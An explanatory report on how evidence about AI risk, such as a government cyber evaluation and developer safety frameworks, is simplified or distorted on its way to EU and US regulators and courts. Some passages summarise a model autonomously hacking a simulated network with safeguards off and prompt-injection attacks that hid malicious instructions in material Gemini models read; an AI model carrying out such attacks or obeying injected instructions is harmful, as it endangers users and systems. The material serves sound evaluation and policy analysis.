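# How Evidence About AI Risk Changes on Its Way From Researchers to Regulators and Courts

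## What a safety claim contains and which institutions handle it

A safety claim is a statement about the risk that an AI model poses, together with the evidence and conditions that support it. Most such claims begin with the companies that build the models (developers) or with outside researchers who test them. Other people then rewrite the claims for their own purposes. Committees turn them into technical standards, expert drafters turn them into codes of practice, officials write them into case files, and judges occasionally turn them into findings of fact. The new version is usually shorter or more general than the old one, and people often rely on the new version when they decide whether to release a model, fine a company or pay for better defences.

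### The parts of a safety claim

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the results of an evaluation. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, under stated conditions. Staff ran three OpenAI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

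"An AI model can hack a company network" would be a fair summary of that result, but it would be of little use to anyone making a decision, because the result's meaning depends on seven other pieces of information.

One part of a safety claim is the object tested. The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, so what it tested differs from the product that OpenAI's customers use. The test network matters just as much. Its designers had put it through threat modelling and a security review, and they did not plant a way in. If they had, the 12 successes would mean much less.

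Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. It matters most when a model fails, since a half-hearted test can make a capable model look harmless. Success is stronger evidence because it shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least this much under these conditions, whatever the testers did or didn't try. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but how strongly this suggests that it lacks the ability depends on how hard the testers tried to draw it out.

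GPT-5.6 Sol also serves as a comparator, a reference point for judging the size of a result. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, adds that a third model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which leaves open how many runs began. Comparing models shows how fast ability is growing, but testing whether they outperform a skilled human attacker would require a human comparator.

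A threshold is a line that turns a measured result into a category or a duty. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" cyber level in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second. One simulated network, however well defended, is not "many" real critical systems, so the same 12 successes may be strong evidence that a model meets the second condition but weak evidence that it meets the first. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical, and wrote that it could not rule out Critical for its then-upcoming Astra model.

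A safety claim also includes the mitigation state, meaning whether testers obtained the result with safeguards on or off. The institute's staff tested with them off and warned in the abstract that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Turning safeguards off is a sensible way to measure ability, because the ability remains if safeguards fail, but it is a poor way to measure what an ordinary user could do now.

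A score of 12 wins in 12 runs leaves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is statistical and easy to calculate. A model that fails one time in five would still win 12 independent runs in a row with probability 0.8¹², or about 7%, so the score is good evidence of a high success rate but falls well short of proving a perfect one. The second comes from the test conditions and is harder to quantify. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. More runs would not remove either problem, and the score alone doesn't show how much they helped the model.

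The last element is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, which needs its own evidence. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), citing offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. This comparison is relevant, but it does not by itself show how often attacks succeed. It also concerns GPT-6 Astra, whereas the hacking result of 12 out of 12 is for GPT-6.2 Astra. Drawing a conclusion about real-world danger from that result requires safeguard evidence for the same model and a judgement about who would attack what.

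### Who writes what, and for whom

Evidence usually passes through the layers below, but it can skip some of them. A regulator may read a developer's test report directly, for example, and a court may never see a standard.

| Layer | What it produces | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and developers | Evaluation reports, system cards, safety frameworks, risk reports | Other researchers, customers, journalists, authorities |
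| Standards bodies | Technical standards | Developers, auditors, authorities |
| Code of Practice | Commitments, and the model reports that signatories write under them | Developers, the EU's AI Office |
| Authorities | Guidance, requests for information, incident files, decisions | Developers, other authorities, courts |
| Courts | Rulings | The parties, authorities, later courts |

Three kinds of document published by developers come up often in this report. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. A safety framework is a standing document that sets out thresholds and what the developer will do when a model crosses them. A risk report, published periodically, gives the developer's argument for how much risk its models pose.

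Britain's AI Security Institute also belongs in this first layer, although it is part of the state. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot fine OpenAI or hold back a release, and its findings have an effect only when somebody else acts on them. That happened quickly with Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

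Standards bodies write for engineers and auditors who need a procedure that works for many products. In EU law, the important kind of standard is the harmonised standard, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request and which has a special legal effect, described below. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose AI models when the Code of Practice appeared in 2025.

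The duties themselves come from the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly, models whose advanced capabilities could do serious harm at scale across the EU (the Act presumes such capabilities above a set amount of training compute). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the "provider" of such a model, which is the Act's word for a developer, has four duties:

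- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Article 53 also requires a developer to keep technical documentation of its testing and results, and to provide it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 does not address comparators or whether safeguards should be on or off during a test. Legislation normally omits such details because it has to outlast any one testing method, but somebody must supply them.

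For now, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does this. It is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how that chapter works. Signatories must look for systemic risks arising from their particular model, and must always assess four specified ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They then evaluate the model, work through scenarios, estimate harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers and a safety margin for what they don't know.

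Most parts of a safety claim reappear in this procedure. Elicitation is required, since signatories have to draw out a model's abilities in realistic conditions, including with tools attached. The tiers are thresholds, and the margin is an allowance for uncertainty. Mitigation state is also relevant, because evaluators' access may extend to versions of a model with minimal guardrails, as Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Signatories send the assessment to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Because this report is for a regulator and a system card is for the public, a developer may describe the same test twice for readers with different needs.

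In the United States, California's SB 53 covers some of the same evidence. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, the law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even language that sounds voluntary in a company's framework therefore becomes a legal commitment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires large developers to send the Office regular updates, by default every quarter, but these need to contain only summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

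SB 53's list of risks differs slightly from the European Code's. SB 53 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, autonomous cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or autonomously commit crimes such as murder or extortion. Only the Code lists harmful manipulation. A result like Zero Energy fits both lists, but a finding that a model is dangerously persuasive, which clearly belongs in a report to EU authorities, has no obvious place in a report to California's.

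New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Courts are the last to receive the evidence and see the least of it. Under the AI Act, a company fined by the Commission can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the EU. In California, the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover a penalty. In both places, judges see a selection of the evidence, chosen by parties who want to win, and they rule on a legal question that may differ from the one the testers were trying to answer.

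### Relying on a code is not a presumption of conformity

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act give developers two ways to show that they comply. Until a harmonised standard is published, they may "rely on" a code of practice. Once there is a standard, they may follow it, which gives them a presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers the duty. Developers who do neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

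With a presumption, a developer that follows the standard counts as compliant, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the Code only gives a developer a recognised way to argue that it complies. The Commission weighs adherence as evidence but can still find, on the facts, that the developer fell short. If the presumption applied, an official could confirm that the developer had followed the standard and be inclined to look no further. Without it, the underlying evaluations remain relevant, as do the conditions under which they were run.

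The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, did not change this part of the law. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, its main effect is to postpone most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the two routes in the same words as before. If anything, the amendments make the point plainer, since the legislators wrote in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that codes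 of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

They gave that as a reason to simplify the procedure. The Commission could previously approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it general validity. The Omnibus removes that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. It had already endorsed the 2025 Code in an opinion of 1 August that year, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, which presumably now means "assessed as adequate", the phrase in the recital.

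There is also a smaller error in recital 41, which cites Article 54(2) as the provision that lets developers rely on codes. Article 54(2) is about authorised representatives, and the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2). Osborne Clarke's version followed the official text and copied the error. It has a footnote at Article 54(2) referring readers to recital 41, and none at Article 55(2).

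Published accounts differ on whether adherence to the Code creates a presumption of conformity. DLA Piper (2025), writing in the month the Code came out, correctly said that adherence can help demonstrate compliance but brings no presumption. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing a year later, state that compliance with the Code "provides a presumption of conformity". A LexisNexis summary contains both versions, first the presumption and then, a sentence or two later, the correct wording about relying on codes as evidence. The mistake is easy to make because the two phrases appear side by side in the same paragraph of the Act, and "presumption of conformity" is familiar from decades of European product law.

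### Simplification, distortion and loss

Not every change to a claim is damage. Three words will keep the different kinds apart.

**Simplification** removes detail without changing the conclusion a reader should draw for their purpose. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on one set rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". The sentence "The newer model is clearly better at hacking" omits nearly all of this, but it is accurate for a reader who only wants to know whether hacking ability is rising or falling.

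**Distortion** changes the meaning of a claim, so that a reader who trusts the new version believes something false. The supposed presumption of conformity is an example. A company lawyer who believed in it would think that following the Code gave the company a legal protection that it does not give.

**Loss** occurs when every remaining statement is true but the text has dropped a condition the reader needs and gives no way to recover it. The headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, is accurate, but someone who reads only the headline cannot tell that the safeguards were off or that the network had no defenders. The two-sentence description attached to Constantin's article on the same result keeps the first condition in three words, "with safeguards off".

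Whether a simplification loses something important depends on the reader. Someone following the general trend doesn't need to know that no model solved an Elite challenge, but for a bank deciding whether its best-protected systems are still out of reach, that may be the only one of Irregular's results that matters.

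## Theories of why claims lose their conditions as they travel

Someone who shortens a safety claim rarely knows who will read it next. A developer's staff may write a sentence for a manager who only wants to know whether a release can go ahead, and months later a regulator may rely on the same sentence for a different decision. Sociologists and organisation theorists studied this problem in missile guidance, the space shuttle programme and epidemic modelling long before system cards existed. Their explanations are easiest to compare using a small invented case.

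### Two models with the same label

Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 50 hacking tasks. Its safety framework sets the threshold at 50%, or 25 tasks. The older model solves 5 and the newer one solves 19. The developer accurately reports both as "below threshold".

Fifty tasks make a small sample, so each score is only an estimate of how often the model would succeed on tasks of this kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that underlying rate, using a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version, the Wald interval, puts an equal margin on either side of the observed rate, and it works badly for small samples. A model that solved none of the 50 tasks would get an interval of zero width, as if the testers had proved that it could never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers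 change their safety frameworks, prefers it for small samples. With an observed rate p, n tasks and z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the newer model this gives about 26% to 52%, and for the older one about 4% to 21%.

The newer model's range includes 50%, so its true success rate could still be at or above the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 19 or fewer of the 50 tasks in about 6% of tests, and 5 or fewer in about two tests per billion.

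A regulator who receives only the two labels can't tell that one of the models is close to the threshold, that the score nearly quadrupled from one model to the next, or how much the results depend on elicitation. The newer model would cross the threshold if it solved six more tasks, which better prompts or tools might make possible, whereas the older model would need to solve 20 more. The intervals don't account for differences in elicitation, only for chance in the sample of tasks.

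### Four explanations

The oldest explanation is uncertainty absorption, a term from management theory that March and Simon use in *Organizations* (1993; first published 1958). People draw a conclusion from a body of evidence, then pass on the conclusion in place of the evidence. In the invented case, this happens when somebody turns "19 of 50" into "below threshold". Later readers cannot check the conclusion, so they have to decide how far they trust the person who drew it, which gives whoever writes the first summary considerable influence. This can happen without bad motives, because an organisation could hardly function if every manager reread the raw data. The theory predicts that conclusions outlast their evidence and that a large loss can come early, when someone first draws an inference. It gives no reason to expect that reassuring conclusions lose their evidence more often than alarming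 ones.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that confidence in a technology is highest among people who are committed to it but only use the knowledge that others produce about it. He proposed the idea in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book on nuclear missile guidance, and returned to it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). The people who produce the knowledge have more doubts because they have seen the guesswork that went into it, so MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most. Outsiders also have more doubts, especially if they distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, which is the trough. If AI testing follows the same pattern, the engineers who wrote the 50 tasks will worry about the badly designed ones, while a product manager or a friendly official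 one step away will treat the score as reliable.

Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013), in *Wrong, but Useful*, found part of this pattern in disease modelling. They drew on documents about livestock epidemics and 24 interviews with scientists, policymakers and other users of models, and their findings mostly concern Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. Modellers knew their models' weaknesses but worried that full candour would reduce their influence. One wondered how hard to push good advice if being open about the uncertainty might lead officials to ignore it. One user assumed that "some sort of scientists" had verified the model before it arrived. Other users, unlike those MacKenzie described, wanted to know more about the uncertainty but lacked the expertise to judge it. The trough may therefore result as much from users' limited expertise as from their lack of curiosity.

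Modellers don't always express doubt about their own models either. In one scientific paper that Christley and colleagues examined, modellers wrote that their simulation could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A report to Britain's environment department, completed the following year and sharing one author with the paper, described results for individual farms as so uncertain that they were of limited use. The shared author was presumably about as close to the model as before, but was now writing for different readers.

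Lahsen, an anthropologist who interviewed and observed climate modellers, goes further in criticising the trough. Several institutions both contribute to and use a large climate model, so it is hard to separate producers from users. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Both objections apply to AI. A developer produces test results and then uses them to decide on a release, so it belongs in two places on MacKenzie's graph, and it may still miss the model's flaws despite being close to it.

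Structural secrecy explains the loss of conditions by the division of labour. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) identified knowledge scattered in silos within NASA as one cause of its decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) describes an extreme version, in which a series of acts, each legitimate by itself, adds up to a violation that some of the participants know nothing about. Something similar could easily happen to the 50-task test. One team writes the tasks and knows that four of them have a bug. Another team runs the test and knows that the model ran out of time on several more. A third writes the system card and knows neither fact. The score is then published without two conditions that a reader would want, even though nobody has lied or kept a secret.

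Zhu uses this to predict what published documents will leave out. People who write a list of changes to a safety framework include the changes they know they made and omit any they didn't notice. The gaps should therefore be uneven, but they should omit good and bad news at similar rates.

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt some formal procedures because outsiders expect to see them, then keep those procedures apart from the daily work. They called this decoupling. A developer might publish a thorough testing procedure while staff with a deadline follow a shorter one. Similarly, one of the users whom Christley and colleagues interviewed said that government officials who have already made a decision may want evidence mainly to "tick this box", and then care less about how uncertain it is. As Zhu points out, decoupling predicts that if the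 version outsiders see exists to satisfy them, unfavourable facts should be harder to find in it than favourable ones.

Researchers can therefore test structural secrecy against decoupling by counting whether good or bad news disappears more often, and the audits of published safety documents include such a count. If more bad news disappears, that would favour decoupling but not prove it, because structural secrecy predicts an even pattern only if bad news is no further from the writers than good news. If the specialists who find problems work in a separate security team, while the staff who announce improvements sit beside the people drafting the system card, more bad news than good would go missing even if nobody cared about appearances.

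Any of the four theories could explain a missing caveat, so a single document isn't enough to tell which one applies. The theories also can't show how often conditions disappear, or whether a missing condition would have changed anyone's decision. Scholars have cited *Organizations* heavily for decades but seldom tested its propositions, so its standing as a classic is weak evidence that uncertainty absorption is common in AI companies.

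### The data processing inequality

Mathematics gives a firmer result about what later readers can recover. Let X be a model's true ability, Y its test score, and Z the label that someone derives from the score. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If X leads to Y, and Y alone leads to Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The data processing inequality implies that no rewriting of a test result can contain more information about the model than the result itself. An official can reword scores, average them or turn them into colours on a chart, and each step either preserves the information or loses some.

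The proof is short. There are two ways to divide up what the score and the label together reveal about the model:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Someone who knows the score learns nothing more about the model from the label, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Therefore I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), and the inequality follows because mutual information is never negative. The loss is exactly I(X;Y|Z), which is how much someone who has seen only the label could still learn about the model from the score.

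In the 50-task case, reporting the label instead of the score can lose most of the information. Suppose an official knows that a model's true success rate is either 10% or 40% and considers the two equally likely. Learning which is correct takes one bit of information. The score provides about 0.98 bits on average. The label provides only about 0.05 bits, because even a model with a 40% success rate would score below the threshold nine times out of ten.

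Shortening a claim sometimes loses nothing. If a model solves 19 of 50 equally hard tasks in independent attempts, the number 19 contains as much information about its success rate as a full list of the tasks it solved. If the tasks differ in difficulty, the list matters, because solving the 19 hardest tasks means something different from solving the 19 easiest.

The inequality limits information but not confidence. Someone who has read only "below threshold" may feel surer about the model than the tester who saw the score, as we would expect from MacKenzie's trough.

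It also holds only if Y alone leads to Z. A regulator who can test the model directly has a second source of evidence about X that did not pass through the developer's score, so the label and the new test together may contain more information than the original score. The developer's test logs can help in a similar way because they include details that the score left out. How much testing AI regulators actually do has to be checked against the enforcement record, but aviation gives some reason for caution about what testing can achieve.

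Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. Even a test that sounds simple, firing birds into a running engine, requires contested judgements. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots and argued that faster birds would put less stress on the critical part of the fan blade, while critics wanted 250 knots. FAA staff often lack the detailed technical knowledge to make such decisions, so the agency authorises experienced engineers employed by the manufacturers to check much of the work on its behalf. There were about 3 of these engineers for each FAA certification employee in 1980 and 11 in 1992. An internal review in 1989 found that staff had delegated nearly all the certification work on the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 because they did not know the system well enough to contribute. Downer concludes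 that the FAA in effect assesses the people who build aircraft rather than the aircraft.

This doesn't make the FAA a failure. Downer cites figures in which only 12.5% of major accidents with a known cause between 1982 and 1991 were attributed to the aircraft's design or systems. But it does mean that an AI regulator needs more than access to a model. If its staff relied on the developer to choose the tasks and prompts, the second test would have many of the same blind spots as the first.

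### The case for categories

Law needs labels like "below threshold" because a duty to add safeguards either applies to a model or doesn't, and a developer needs to know which before it plans a release. Categories also make it easier to treat companies alike. A regulator who weighed every score from scratch could reach different decisions on identical results, and developers would have trouble predicting them.

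A category can contain information that a score lacks. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework calls for a judgement, rather than a mechanical decision, about whether a model has reached a threshold. That judgement is based on all the available evidence, including how robust the tests were. When experts have looked at more than the score, the label reflects that other evidence too, so the comparison between 0.98 and 0.05 bits is no longer fair.

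Samadi also defends compression more broadly, because no public document can reproduce a developer's whole internal record. In Samadi's view, shortening is acceptable when a reader can still reconstruct the main steps from task to result, threshold, safeguards and remaining risk. The main example is OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which rated the model "Medium" for persuasion. The model's voice mode rated low, and its text mode crossed into medium only "marginally". AI-written material beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall. The card included all this, so a careful reader could see how weak the "Medium" was. Samadi expects the label to be repeated more widely than the word "marginally", which seems likely, but anyone who doubts the label can check it against the card.

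By this standard, the problem with "below threshold" in the 50-task case is easy to fix by adding the score. "Below threshold (19 of 50 tasks, 95% interval 26–52%, threshold 50%)" keeps the legal category and fits on one line. The need for a category therefore does little to justify dropping the score, though it is a better reason to leave out the tasks themselves, which could fill hundreds of pages and might help an attacker.

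A claim that can be traced back to its source may still rest on an unsound test. Samadi describes tests in which Google DeepMind's researchers hid malicious instructions in material that the company's Gemini models would read. Attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. A system card could have reported that drop with every condition attached, and readers would still have concluded that the newer model was much safer. But when the researchers tuned their attacks against Gemini 2.5, one method succeeded 94.6% of the time.

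## Experiments on how people read and repeat risk information

Researchers can't easily measure how much of a safety claim is lost between a tester and a regulator, because developers never release much of the original material. In an experiment, researchers choose the original material and can count how much of it people pass on. Most of the relevant experiments are about chemicals, climate change or unemployment figures, but they provide rates of loss, which the theories do not.

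### Passing a message along a chain

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain had 18 minutes to read six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. Only the first person saw the articles. The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information in the transcripts and tracked each one.

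In one chain, described as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two positions. After that, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each retelling, so it had roughly a one in three chance of surviving five more. We would expect heavy early losses from uncertainty absorption, but the first speaker was also working from memory, which someone summarising a document doesn't have to do.

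The messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87% at the tenth. One chain ended up talking about breastfeeding and another about Greenpeace protests. Two officials at the ends of different chains could therefore disagree simply because they had heard different facts.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the alarming statements remained by the tenth person in the chain, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. People who considered triclosan dangerous tended to make the message more alarming, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Participants gave their opinions after their conversations, so the message may also have shaped those opinions.

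Listeners' views tended to move towards the message they heard. The correlation between how far a message differed from a listener's initial view and how far the listener moved was 0.55. This probably overstates the influence, because both quantities subtract the initial view, so any error in measuring that view would by itself produce a positive correlation. The measure of initial views was also rough. Participants didn't know about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. In the researchers' computer simulations, messages usually became extreme after 50 retellings, but this is even weaker evidence because the researchers built in the assumption that speakers tilt messages.

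In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran a similar experiment in writing, with 154 people in 14 chains. Half the chains discussed nuclear energy and half discussed food additives. The source documents contained equal numbers of positive and negative statements, but 74% of participants' statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about additives were negative. Even in writing, more than a third of statements were lost at each step. The participants, whose average age was about 23, had little at stake beyond a chance to win a £20 voucher.

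Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position, and the comparison between them is the experiment's most useful result for regulators. When the sixth person saw only the previous message, 61% of statements were distorted, compared with 20% when the sixth person also saw the original documents. Seeing the documents did not make the messages significantly less negative, although with so few chains the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Access to the source seems to help people get the facts right, but may do less to correct an overall impression they have already picked up.

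In both experiments, alarming statements survived retelling better than reassuring ones, whereas decoupling predicts that organisations will lose more bad news than good. Both can be true, because the people in the chains had no product to release or reputation to protect. The experiments show that retelling can skew a message, but not in which direction it would skew a developer's summary.

Language models now do some of the retelling. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had to share the important parts with another AI agent. Of 26 facts and qualifications in the article, about 9 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The triclosan speakers had lost every type of information at similar rates, but the model tended to keep names and places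 while dropping hedges and details of the evidence. People who read the results of such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. Real safety claims don't go through 100 identical rewrites, and other models might behave differently. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an AI summary by how authoritative it sounds.

### What readers think "very likely" means

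Readers can also misunderstand a phrase that reaches them unchanged. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, attaches numerical meanings to terms such as "very likely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, others could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term. The table below compares the median estimates of people who saw a range in the sentence with those of everyone else.

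| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no range in sentence | Median estimate, range in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, participants' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Letting participants click to see the IPCC's definitions helped only slightly. Putting the range in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside those definitions from 53% to 41%. Even then, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%, above the 10% maximum that participants had just read.

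The wording of the sentences may explain part of this. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as heat waves being very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" might give a high number for reasons largely unrelated to the probability term.

The broad pattern held in a much larger study that Budescu and other colleagues published in 2014. Adding numbers to the terms raised the share of participants who understood them correctly from 27% to 40%, Verma, Howgego and Padma report in SciDev.Net, so most still got the meaning wrong. The study covered 24 countries and 17 languages, according to Fordham University, and most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that people may have mixed in their own opinions about the climate, even though the researchers had asked them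 not to.

One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had attended a report's launch and none had seriously objected to the terms. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms. Someone who thinks "very likely" means 70% has no reason to complain, and may never find out that the IPCC uses it to mean more than 90%.

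Two phrases can also suggest similar probabilities while drawing attention to different outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 UK residents read about a possible flood. Those who read "the likelihood is low" put the chance at about 18% on average, and those who read "there is a small probability" put it at 15%. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 86% of the first group chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 43% of the second. "A small probability" may therefore be the better phrase for an official who needs to prepare for an improbable disaster.

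### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Some of the epidemic modellers interviewed by Christley and colleagues feared that being open about uncertainty would reduce their influence. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it reduces trust, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one version, participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

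Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit verbal warning reduced it by 0.55. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the plain number would trust it more than a random person who saw the range about 54% of the time, and more than one who saw the verbal warning about 65% of the time. No effect would be 50%. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal warning and hardly at all with the range.

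The researchers then tested a numerical range in a live BBC News article about unemployment. The 1,531 readers noticed the uncertainty, but it did not significantly affect their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results for COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people. A numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

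The modellers' fear therefore seems exaggerated, at least for uncertainty expressed as a range. A small fall in trust isn't necessarily bad either, because readers who assumed a figure was exact should trust it a little less when they learn it isn't.

However, readers seem able to repeat a range accurately without knowing whether it is wide for that kind of measurement. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In the climate study, by contrast, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones back. A system card that gives an interval should therefore also state whether the interval includes the threshold.

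### Officials and experts as readers

Most participants in these studies were members of the public reading short messages. A regulator has staff, more time and often a legal right to ask for documents, while participants in the chain experiments couldn't question the original author. We therefore can't assume that the AI Office would lose information at the same rates. The sixth-position result suggests that the right to ask for the original makes a difference if officials use it.

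Even experts can disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Such a low figure may be reasonable, since a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is high for anyone about to cross the slope.

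The best evidence on officials comes from the 2015 climate summit in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, asked 217 policymakers there how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100, then showed them climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and asked again. Most moved towards the forecasts, but on average their new answers stayed closer to their old ones than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar expectations and moved further.

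The policymakers may have read the forecasts correctly but doubted that countries would follow that path of emissions, or hesitated to contradict their governments' negotiating positions. Still, policymakers who saw every model's estimate as a dot on the chart generally ended up closer to the forecasts than those who saw only an average and a range. The format had no significant effect on the students. A test on students alone would have missed the benefit, which is a good reason to test AI reports on the officials who will use them.

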